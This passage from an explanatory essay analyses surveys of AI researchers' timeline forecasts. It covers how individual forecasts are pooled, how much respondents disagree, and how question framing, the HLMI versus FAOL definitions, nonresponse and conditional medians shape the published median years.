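| 5 | 23% | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.038 | 21% |
| 20 | 53% | 0.249 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 41% |
| 50 | 72% | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 37% |
| 100 | 85% | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.037 | 29% |

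The forecaster with the earliest timeline is almost sure that HLMI will arrive within 20 years, while the one with the latest thinks it unlikely, so disagreement makes up about 41% of the total at that point. The share is smaller at 5 years, when two of the three forecasters give low probabilities, and at 100 years, when two are nearly certain.

### Why the difference matters when news arrives

Someone who reads the pool as one person's uncertainty will misjudge how far new evidence should move it. Suppose two groups each give an average probability of 50% that HLMI arrives by 2050. Everyone in the first group says 50%, while the second is split evenly between 5% and 95%. Then a research result comes out, and everyone agrees that it is three times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. In the first group, each person's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the average rises to 75%. In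 the second, the forecasts become 14% and 98%, and the average rises only to 56%.

News that raises everyone's odds by a small fraction ε raises each person's probability by about ε · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average rises by about ε times the "uncertainty within" term in the formula above. A reader who treats the average as one person's forecast would instead raise it by about ε · p(1 − p). In the three-person example at 20 years, the "uncertainty within" term is 0.147 and p(1 − p) is 0.249, so the average would move only 59% as far as that reader expects.

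If half the forecasters give 5% and half give 95%, it would be worth asking both sides for their reasons, because at least one side must be badly mistaken about something. Asking is less likely to help if everyone gives 50% for the same reasons, since the missing information probably isn't available to any of them.

### How far apart the 2023 respondents were

AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2023 round that "individuals disagreed a lot". Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show roughly how much. Each cell below gives the 15th percentile, the median and the 85th percentile, so about 70% of the answers lie between the first and last numbers.

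| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 0% / 10% / 50% | 0% / 0% / 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% / 30% / 75% | 0% / 2% / 30% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 10% / 50% / 95% | 0% / 10% / 60% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 / 5 / 20 | 10 / 40 / 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 / 20 / 50 | 20 / 70 / 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 / 50 / 100 | 35 / 100 / 500 |

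Everyone in a given cell answered the same question with the same framing, so differences in wording can't explain the spread within a cell, though they do add to the spread of the combined curves.

Among respondents who gave their HLMI answers in years, at least 15% thought HLMI was 90% likely within 15 years, while at least another 15% thought it would take 20 years or more to become even 10% likely. These forecasts directly contradict each other, so whether or not HLMI arrives by October 2038, at least 15% of the group will have given the actual outcome a chance of 10% or less. Grace and colleagues note more generally that such different answers limit how many respondents can be close to the truth, but they add that the average of many noisy predictions has still been fairly accurate in other fields.

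People disagree even more about FAOL, relative to how unsure they say they are. The median answers for when FAOL has a 10% and a 90% chance of having happened are 40 and 100 years, a factor of 2.5. The answers for a 50% chance range from 20 years at the 15th percentile of respondents to 200 years at the 85th, a factor of 10. For HLMI the corresponding factors are 10 and about 7. This comparison is rough, because the median answers for 10% and 90% may come from different people.

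We can also use the published percentiles to estimate how much of the variance in the real data comes from disagreement. If the answers are spread evenly between those percentiles, the 40-year answers for HLMI have a variance of about 0.11, out of a total p(1 − p) of 0.25. For FAOL within 50 years, the variance is about 0.08 out of 0.19. Disagreement would then account for a little over 40% of the total in both cases, much like in the three-person example. Without that assumption, the percentiles still imply a share of at least roughly a fifth.

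These estimates assume that every answer is exactly what the respondent believes. A respondent who writes 100% but would accept 95% on reflection makes disagreement look slightly larger and personal uncertainty smaller. Careless answers also count as disagreement, because the formula treats a number typed without much thought the same as an unusual view.

Respondents also disagree widely about when machines could do a single occupation, a less demanding milestone than HLMI or FAOL. In Adamczewski's example, respondents gave the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. The middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 98%.

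Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Yet among those who gave dates, the median answer for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing was 20 years, and at least 30% answered either 8 years or less or 50 years or more. Some of them may not consider that a lot of disagreement on such an uncertain question.

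### Two clusters in the FAOL curves

A wide range can come from people spread evenly across it or from two groups at its ends. Adamczewski checked which was the case with histograms of the fitted curves at chosen dates. For FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found a large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, and called opinion "extremely polarised".

The average FAOL curve is at roughly 35% in 2080 and 45% in 2100, based on a straight line between its 20% and 50% dates. But many of the fitted curves are close to either 0% or 100% by 2100, so the average does not show that forecasters generally consider FAOL by then nearly a toss-up.

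The fitting probably exaggerates the clusters somewhat, since least squares can push a curve too close to 0% or 100%. But the raw answers contain the same two groups. Among respondents who gave dates for FAOL, at least 15% expected a 90% chance within 35 years (by 2058), and at least 15% expected the chance to stay below 10% until 2123 or later. In 2080, the first group is therefore above 90% and the second below 10%, whichever curve the analysts fit.

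For HLMI, Adamczewski saw no strong split into two clusters at any date. The average therefore reflects individual opinion better for HLMI than for FAOL, although individual forecasts still range very widely.

### Differences between regions

An average can also hide a difference between identifiable groups. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues built separate average curves by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. The published curve reached 50% after 45 years, but the curve for Asia reached it after 30 and the one for North America after 74. The figures for the two countries with the most respondents were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

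The survey used each respondent's undergraduate institution as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia when they answered. North Americans still gave much later dates than Asians in a regression that also included gender, citations, seniority and question framing. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates.

The regional gap for FAOL was larger, with medians of 104 years for Asia, 131 for Europe and 169 for North America. Fewer than a hundred people answered that question in 2016, so each median comes from a small group. The same table covers single occupations, but three of its rows appear to have the wrong labels. The table lists 10 to 20 years until automation for surgeons and 31 to 46 for truck drivers, while the paper's abstract gives 2053 for surgeons and 2027 for truck drivers.

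Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than that of all other regions combined. This doesn't show that the earlier 44-year gap shrank, because that gap was between Asia and North America alone.

Region nevertheless explains little of the disagreement in 2023. As before, the variance between respondents can be split into variance within regions and variance between them. About 39% of the HLMI respondents with a known region had studied in Asia. Even if their average probability at the 40-year horizon were 15 points higher than everyone else's, which is probably more than an 11-year gap implies, the difference would contribute only about 0.005 to a variance of 0.11. Time in the field and citation count had no significant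 effect in 2023 either, so most of the disagreement is between researchers with similar backgrounds on these measures.

### What the confidence band measures

The published charts of the average curve show a shaded band around it labeled "95% Confidence Interval". The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average. A casual reader may wrongly assume that 95% of researchers' forecasts fall inside it.

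Grace and colleagues produced the band for the first round by bootstrapping. The software drew a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, with replacement, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. It averaged the curves in the new sample and repeated the process 10,000 times. For each year, the band covers the middle 95% of these averages. The software kept each person's three answers together because they are not independent evidence.

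For a large sample, the half-width of the band at a given date is close to

1.96 · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the respondents' probabilities and n is their number. The 40-year HLMI answers suggest an s of about 33 percentage points. With the 461 HLMI respondents of 2022, the band would extend about 3.0 points either side of the average. With the 1,714 of 2023, it would extend about 1.6 points, even if opinions were exactly as far apart as before. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that the 2023 band is thinner because the sample is larger, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

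The formula also limits how wide the band can be. Disagreement is greatest when half the respondents say 0% and half say 100%, which makes s 50 points. Even then, with 1,714 people, the band would reach only 2.4 points either side of the average, so a thin band is compatible with any amount of disagreement. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

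He considers the confidence band of secondary importance for samples this large, which is reasonable for HLMI. The band matters more for FAOL, where the samples are smaller and the curve is flatter. The FAOL median came from 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022. If s was around 40 points, the difference between the two averages at a given date has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The 2022 median was 28 years later than the 2016 median, but on curves that flat, 28 years amounts to about 10 points at most, so chance differences in who answered could have produced the whole shift.

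The same caution applies to Grace and colleagues' test of the drop in HLMI dates between 2022 and 2023. After they trimmed the extremes, the mean 50% answer had fallen by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. This is good evidence that the average changed, but it doesn't show whether most people moved their dates by about 12 years or some moved them much further while others stayed put.

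Another chart in the papers shows a different kind of interval for each milestone, a horizontal line from the year when the average curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. The caption calls this "an aggregate of uncertainty expressed by participants", but the line's length also depends on how much the participants disagree. In the three-person example, the pool's line would run from 5.5 to 57 years, so its later end is about ten times as far away as its earlier end. For each respondent alone, the later end is only 4.8 times as far away.

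### Ways of showing the spread

The ESPAI papers show the range of opinion mainly by drawing a random selection of individual curves behind the average. Each curve is one person's fitted forecast, so readers can see that some people expect a sudden rise and others a slow one. But readers can't easily judge from overlapping curves how many people hold a given view, and a few dozen curves can miss a minority view altogether. If 5% of respondents share an unusual forecast, a random selection of 30 curves has a 21% chance of including none of theirs.

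Adamczewski replaced the random curves and the confidence band with a shaded area that covers the middle half of respondents at each date, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. He is more confident in this change than in his other three main changes to the presentation. In his merged sample of HLMI and FAOL answers, the shading runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. He also tried shading the middle 70%, 80% and 95%, but found these areas less informative because they fill so much of the chart.

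The shading is designed to leave out the half of respondents with the most extreme views at each date. It also can't show clusters, since a shaded area from 5% to 95% looks the same whether answers are spread evenly across it or crowded at both ends. Histograms like the ones he made for FAOL do show clusters, but each covers only one date, so a reader needs several to follow a curve.

Neither the shading nor a set of histograms shows whose forecast is whose. Here are two imaginary groups of three people, with their probabilities of arrival by 2040 and by 2060:

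| | By 2040 | By 2060 | Between 2040 and 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first person | 10% | 55% | 45% |
| Group 1, second person | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Group 1, third person | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Group 2, first person | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Group 2, second person | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Group 2, third person | 50% | 55% | 5% |

At each date, the two groups have the same set of probabilities, so their averages, shaded areas and histograms are identical. But the people in Group 1 nearly agree about the chance of arrival between 2040 and 2060, while estimates in Group 2 range from 5% to 80%. Like the median curve, the edges of Adamczewski's shading need not match any one person's forecast.

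Giving the share of respondents at or above a threshold can convey some of the spread without a chart. Portfolio reports only the median year for HLMI in the fourth round. But for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, it gives an average of 18.2% and adds that 51% of respondents said at least 10% and 26% said at least 25%. Similar shares for the chance of HLMI by a fixed date would show much more of the disagreement than the median year does.

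To show how good or bad respondents expect HLMI to be, Grace and colleagues drew 800 randomly chosen answers as thin vertical bars side by side, ordered from the most optimistic respondent to the most pessimistic. Each bar is divided into five colours that show one person's probabilities, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Analysts could chart timing the same way by dividing each bar into periods, such as before 2040, 2040 to 2060, 2060 to 2100, and later or never. Several colours within a bar would show that the respondent is unsure, and differences between bars would show disagreement, although the exact divisions would still depend on the fitted curves.

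## How question wording and choice of respondents move the curve

In 2023, ESPAI's two question framings produced very different average curves for HLMI, even though respondents were assigned to them at random and the two groups should therefore have held similar opinions. Grace and colleagues report that the average curve reached 50% after 17 years for the 875 people who gave dates (fixed probabilities) and after 34 years for the 837 who gave probabilities (fixed years). Using only one framing would have changed the headline year from 2047 to 2040 or 2057.

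The published median of 2047 partly reflects the even split of the sample between two question framings. Going by their raw averages, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of the milestone by 2047 at about 39%, so those who gave dates must have averaged about 60%. If two thirds of the sample had received the fixed-years framing instead of half, the median would have been around 2051.

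The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it extends to narrower milestones. Adamczewski gives the example of when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. The median respondent who stated probabilities gave 50% for 2043, while about 85% of those who stated dates put the 50% point at 2043 or sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), by a different team, found the effect in a separate 2019 sample and estimated that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter, close to the 50% in the 2023 ESPAI data.

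Framing distorts comparisons between rounds less, because every round used both framings. Even the half of the 2023 sample with the later forecast gave 34 years, which was shorter than the 37 years from the whole 2022 sample.

### Why people who give probabilities expect later dates

The existing data rule out chance and curve fitting as explanations for the gap. With about 850 people in each half, and answers as spread out as those for HLMI, random assignment would rarely separate the two averages by more than 3 percentage points at a given date, but the actual gap in 2047 is about 20 points. The raw answers also differ before any curve is fitted. The median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away, but the median probability for 20 years was 30%.

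The remaining explanations concern how people arrive at a number. Grace and colleagues report the effect but don't test any of them. One possibility is that asking for the date of a 90% chance implies that the milestone will happen. A doubter asked this way has to type a number of years or write "never", which few people did, while a doubter in the other half can enter 0%. People may also be reluctant to give a high probability to any particular deadline, or to name a date beyond their own lifetime.

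Another possible explanation is that respondents take the horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the plausible range. But if they treated the middle horizon as the middle of that range, they would answer about 50% for 20 years, not 30%.

Researchers could test how the choice of horizons affects answers by asking some people about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 20, 50 and 100. They could also ask the same people the question in both framings, point out any conflict between their answers and let them revise. ESPAI uses only one framing for each respondent, so its data cannot show which answer people would keep.

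### Every task before every occupation

The wording of the milestone matters even more. The average curve for FAOL reached 50% later than the one for HLMI by about 75 years in the 2016 round, 104 years in 2022, and 69 years in 2023. Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years for the 2024 round.

These gaps are puzzling because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can apparently do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. In terms of the curves, this means

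F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t) for every date t

The 2023 averages break this rule by a wide margin. In 2051, the HLMI curve is at about 52% and the FAOL curve is at 20%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the gap look less strange than it is, because it defines HLMI as machines that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is close to Müller and Bostrom's wording but is not ESPAI's definition. Under this definition, HLMI would be a much easier milestone than FAOL and should come first.

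The contradiction is between two random groups from the same population, not within any one person's answers, because nobody's forecasts entered both curves. If the HLMI group had answered the FAOL question instead, its average would have been close to the FAOL group's. Many of its members would therefore have given a much later date for FAOL than they gave for HLMI, although some might have changed their answers if they had seen both questions together.

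The conflict appears even in the questions about single occupations. In the 2023 chart of milestones by Grace and colleagues, the median dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are also later than the median date for HLMI. If these medians were right, machines could do every task before they could do a surgeon's job.

### What might explain the gap

The two questions differ in several ways besides "task" and "occupation":

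| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Required state of the machines | They "can accomplish" the tasks | They "could be built" |
| Assumption about science | No major negative disruption | None stated |
| Earlier questions in the same block | None about particular occupations | Four named occupations, then one the respondent expects to be among the last |
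| Longest horizon under fixed years | 40 years | 50 years |

The horizons can't be the main cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers. Both questions include a 20-year horizon, at which the median answers were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. People who gave dates never saw the horizons, yet their median answers for a 50% chance were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The phrase "could be built" should, if anything, make the FAOL dates earlier, since it doesn't require the machines to exist already.

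The missing assumption about science could delay FAOL, because respondents may allow for wars or a collapse of research. But it would have to do a great deal of work. Suppose it were the only difference between the questions, and let d be the probability of a major disruption by 2051. The chance of FAOL by then must be at least the chance of no disruption times the chance of HLMI without one:

0.20 ≥ (1 − d) · 0.52

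This requires d to be at least 62%, so AI researchers would need to think a major disruption to science within 28 years is more likely than not. That seems too pessimistic to explain most of the gap.

The questions asked before FAOL are a more promising explanation. FAOL requires the last occupation to become automatable, and respondents have already named a candidate and predicted a date for it when they answer. HLMI requires the hardest task, but its respondents are not prompted to think of one. Many respondents apparently had work close to their own in mind, since the late occupations named in 2023 were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

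The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit the idea that people base their FAOL answer on the occupation they have just considered. Among people who gave dates, the trimmed mean for a 50% chance moved 38 years earlier for FAOL and 32 years earlier for the respondent's chosen last occupation, compared with 12 years for HLMI. The evidence is weak, though, because the 95% intervals run from 13 to 62 years for the FAOL change and from 5 to 59 years for the last-occupation change.

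People may also think an occupation includes more than its tasks, such as responsibility for the result. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. According to Portfolio, the team still considered it unexplained in the 2024 round but thought the different definitions and questions might contribute. To test this directly, researchers could add the assumption about science to some FAOL questionnaires and remove the questions about single occupations from others.

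Another set of questions in the survey provides an indirect check. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues assumed each person's rate of progress would stay constant and found a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The 19-year estimate is probably too long, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The printed formula also divides years worked by the fraction covered, which gives the time from when the person started in the area, not from 2023.

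However, progress in separate areas doesn't show when machines could do everything. Speech recognition could reach human level decades before the hardest task in another area does. The extrapolation is therefore only modest evidence for the date of HLMI.

Grace and colleagues treat both framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the averages. If a seemingly unimportant change of wording moves an average by decades, the average is a poor guide to the real date, even if many people contributed to it. They cite a more extreme case from a 2023 study of existential risk by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. According to AI Impacts, the group with the far lower estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered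 in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts calls this result surprising and knows of no other study that has found it.

### Whether to merge the two milestones

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and merges them into a combined estimate, while keeping the separate results available. He argues that readers will remember a single headline number whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two results lets people choose the one that suits them.

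More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so he resamples the FAOL answers, using some more than once, to give the two questions equal weight.

The weights move the merged median by about 13 years. If each respondent counted once, HLMI would have 69% of the weight, and the straight-line estimate of the median under the linear pool would be about 2067 instead of 2080. That difference would depend only on how many people the software happened to send to each question, so Adamczewski has good reason to correct for the imbalance. But the repeated answers add no information, so a confidence band that treated them as extra respondents would be too narrow.

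Weighting the two questions equally is still a judgement. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, the HLMI answers are too early, the FAOL answers are too late, or both. Equal weights make sense for a reader with no view on which question produces better forecasts. Other readers might favour FAOL because they think considering a difficult occupation improves people's judgement, or HLMI because they trust the extrapolation from rates of progress.

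One objection to merging the questions is that they may measure different things. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. If so, half of the merged curve would describe one event and half another, so it would give the probability of neither milestone and its median year would have no clear meaning.

Another objection is that researchers have no settled opinion to average. On this view, they construct a forecast when asked, and the question's wording shapes it. Adamczewski acknowledges that some would call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", and that sensitivity to framing accounts for part of the wide range in his merged chart. He considers the objection rather philosophical and thinks the practical issue is whether to combine the answers.

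He replies that ESPAI already combines answers that differ because of wording. The published HLMI curve merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups, whose medians are 17 years apart, and the papers don't give separate headline figures for the two groups. Anyone who rejects merging because opinions are unstable should also reject the 2047 figure.

Merging the curves is a good answer to the claim that no stable opinion exists, but a weaker answer to the claim that the milestones differ. Answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are, by definition, points on the same curve. HLMI and FAOL share a curve only if the argument about tasks and occupations is right, and respondents may not accept it. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement. A merged curve is most useful as a hedge between two wordings, and it should appear next to the separate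 curves so that readers can see what went into it.

### Who answers the survey

Most people who receive an invitation don't reply, and the curve would be biased if they held different views. At any date, if r is the response rate,

respondents' average − everyone's average = (1 − r) · (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. If the non-respondents would have given HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 40%, rather than the respondents' 50%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%, and the median year would be later, perhaps by a decade or more. At the 2024 round's 10% response rate, the same difference would give an average of 41%. The lower response rate makes little difference by itself, because the size of the shift depends mainly on how far apart respondents and non-respondents are.

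Neither rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. To attract people with no special interest in the topic, they paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. They also described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, so not many people could have seen the questions and then refused to take part.

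The team also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link to HLMI forecasts.

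Region is the clearest exception. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share of the HLMI sample from about 39% to 46%. Seven percent of 11 years is less than one year, so the correction would barely move the median.

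This comparison can't detect a difference in opinion between people with the same background. Someone who finds forecasts about AI pointless may be less likely to reply than a colleague of the same age, country and employer. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined to take part could explain why, but only 12 responded. Two mentioned concerns about the effects of such research.

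### Missing frontier researchers and added venues

The invitations go only to people who published at particular venues, so the sample also misses everyone else. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 round thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underweighted, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. A higher response rate would not fix this, since the missing people are never invited.

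Their absence probably makes the curve later, though the evidence is indirect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth from AI that automates AI research. However, the likelihood of explosive growth is a separate question from the date of HLMI, and 25 chosen interviewees can't show how much the two groups differ across the field.

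Leaving out frontier researchers would probably have little effect on a curve that weights respondents equally. Suppose they should make up 5% of the sample but are all missing, and that on average they would give HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2042. Adding them would raise the average for that year from 50% to 51.5%, which would move the median a year or two earlier. Their absence matters more to a reader who believes frontier researchers know more than other researchers and would therefore give them far more than 5% of the weight.

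The four venues added in 2023 seem to have had little effect. About 58% of that year's participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues found that this group's median dates differed from the other participants' by only 0.25 years for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. Both differences are small compared with the changes of 13 and 48 years since 2022.

A larger share of respondents also finished the survey in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%). The comparison between venues does not test whether the people who stopped early in 2022 had different views from those who finished.

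### Asking the same people again

When a survey uses a new sample, it is hard to tell whether researchers have changed their minds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues therefore contacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. 84 replied, of whom 49 could be matched to their earlier answers. Those 49 received the same HLMI definition and framing as before.

Their pooled median moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 to 57 years even though three years had passed. The change was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 49 people. If their opinions varied as much as those in the 2023 survey, an ordinary average of 49 answers would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points at a given date. An HLMI curve of that period rose by about one point a year near its median, so a 14-year shift is not far outside what chance could produce.

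The people who replied also weren't typical of the original sample. Only 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. A panel can show whether its members changed their minds, but they may differ from other researchers in the field.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They invited 2,652 people and received 524 responses, of which 289 contained usable forecasts for the main milestone. That milestone required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a much easier standard than ESPAI's. Yet the pooled median was 2060, later than the 2058 that the team calculated from the 2016 data for the harder definition.

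Respondents should give an easier milestone an earlier date, so either opinion had shifted toward later dates since 2016 or respondents paid little attention to the definition. The panel's later dates are consistent with such a shift. But the two surveys also took place in different years with different respondents, so isolating the effect of wording would require randomly assigning the two definitions within one survey.

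These medians also come from a different pooling rule, called **median parameters**. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then took the median of everyone's shapes and, separately, the median of everyone's scales. They chose the rule because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. The resulting curve need not resemble the middle respondent's forecast:

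| | Shape | Scale (years) | Median date (years away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1 | 30 | 21 |
| Respondent B | 3 | 40 | 107 |
| Respondent C | 6 | 5 | 28 |
| Median parameters | 3 | 30 | 80 |

The middle respondent expects the 50% point in 28 years, but the pooled curve reaches it in 80 because it combines B's shape with A's scale. The effect was much smaller in the real data. Zhang and colleagues also ran the linear pool, which they had originally planned to use, and found a median year very close to 2060 but a less steep curve. For the 2016 answers, their rule gave 2058, whereas the linear pool had given 2061. This difference is far smaller than either framing effect in ESPAI.

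## Reading and comparing published median years

Zhang and colleagues' 2060 came from medians of fitted parameters and ESPAI's 2047 from an average of probabilities, yet a journalist could call either one "experts' median year". The phrase can also refer to the median of many individual median years, or to the running aggregate on a forecasting website. Even the same year can mean different things. ESPAI's average curve from 2023 reaches 50% in 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives 2047, but as the median answer from a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. They were forecasting a different milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), on the assumption that it arrives before 2100.

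### The middle of a curve and the middle of a list

A median of medians is the middle value in a list of respondents' 50% dates, whereas ESPAI's figure is the date when the average of their curves reaches 50%. For the three respondents with medians of 5, 20 and 80 years, the median of medians is 20 years, and the average curve reaches 50% at 17.3 years.

The median of individual forecasters' 50% dates is also the date when the pointwise median curve reaches 50%. Finding it requires no curve fitting if everyone states a 50% date. Half of the 2023 ESPAI sample stated one for HLMI, and their median answer was 20 years, or 2043. The average of the same people's fitted curves reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040.

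The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians of individual answers. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that "the median expert gives an X% chance" refers to the median of the experts' Xth percentile forecasts. For example, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and gives a 25% chance that the figure is 9% or lower. The 18% and the 9% are medians of two separate sets of forecasts, so they may come from different people.

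For the same question, Murphy and colleagues also built a pooled distribution by averaging the experts' forecasts, as ESPAI does. Their report therefore contains three ranges for one quantity:

| What the range covers | Share of work hours |
|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% |
| Middle half of the experts' own medians | 9% to 30% |
| Median 25th-percentile answer to median 75th-percentile answer | 9% to 28% |

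The pooled range is the widest because it includes both each panelist's own uncertainty and the disagreement between panelists. Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. They use the pool to show the variety of opinion and warn that it is not necessarily the most accurate forecast.

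### The running aggregate on Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people post forecasts and receive scores when the outcomes are known. Its headline figure, called the community prediction, is based on "the median of user forecasts weighted by recency", according to its FAQ. Suppose three users have median years of 2030, 2040 and 2060. With equal weights, the median is 2040. If the 2030 forecast is the newest and has more than half the total weight, the weighted median is 2030.

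That description leaves unclear how the platform handles questions about dates. If it takes a weighted median at each date, its median year is the weighted median of users' median years, much like LEAP's. If it averages users' curves, its median year is the date when a weighted linear pool of them reaches 50%, much like ESPAI's. In a passage on groups of questions, Metaculus refers to "a median or a weighted aggregate", which suggests the rule depends on the question type.

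Metaculus's analysis of its own AI questions describes another aggregate, the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with better records and then extremizes the result. A quoted date should therefore come with the name of the aggregate and the day it was recorded, since users can change their forecasts at any time.

Metaculus users enter a whole distribution, which can be a weighted mix of several, so nobody has to fit a curve to three answers. Some date questions have an open upper end, which lets users put probability on dates beyond the range. If the upper end is closed, all the probability must fall inside the range, so the forecast is in effect conditional on the event happening by the last date.

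*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the platform's AGI definition as both too strict and too lenient. The definition includes robotics, which is lagging, but not long-horizon agency or new scientific insight, so an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The review also suggests that the platform's users are unusually interested in AI.

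Using the same definition, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Because that year marks a 25% chance rather than 50%, it doesn't belong in a list of median years.

### A median year that depends on a condition

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen, assuming it did.

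The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, which requires beating top human performance on most non-physical work tasks, with no cost limit.

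The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming agreement before 2100, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The heading above these results gives 2050 without stating this condition.

Now take one forecaster who holds exactly these views. Her unconditional chance for any year is 0.8 times her conditional chance:

| Year | Chance by then, given agreement before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
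|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

She therefore thinks the panel has a less than even chance of having agreed by 2050. Her unconditional median is the year in which her conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between her 50% and 75% levels, so linear interpolation gives a median of around 2057.

The adjustment grows quickly as the chance of agreement falls. If she put the chance of agreement before 2100 at two-thirds and kept the same conditional dates, her unconditional median would be 2065. If she put it below 50%, she would have no median year before 2100.

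### Why medians across people can't be multiplied

The 40% is correct for one person with those views, but it need not be the panel's median unconditional chance by 2050. The institute took the median of everyone's chance of agreement and, separately, the median of everyone's conditional dates. Here are two imaginary groups of three experts:

| | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Chance by 2050, given agreement | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
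|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first expert | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Group 1, second expert | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Group 1, third expert | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Group 2, first expert | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Group 2, second expert | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Group 2, third expert | 30% | 20% | 6% |

Both groups have a median of 80% in the first column and 50% in the next, which multiply to 40%. But the median unconditional chance is 20% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2, because people in the two groups combined the same answers differently.

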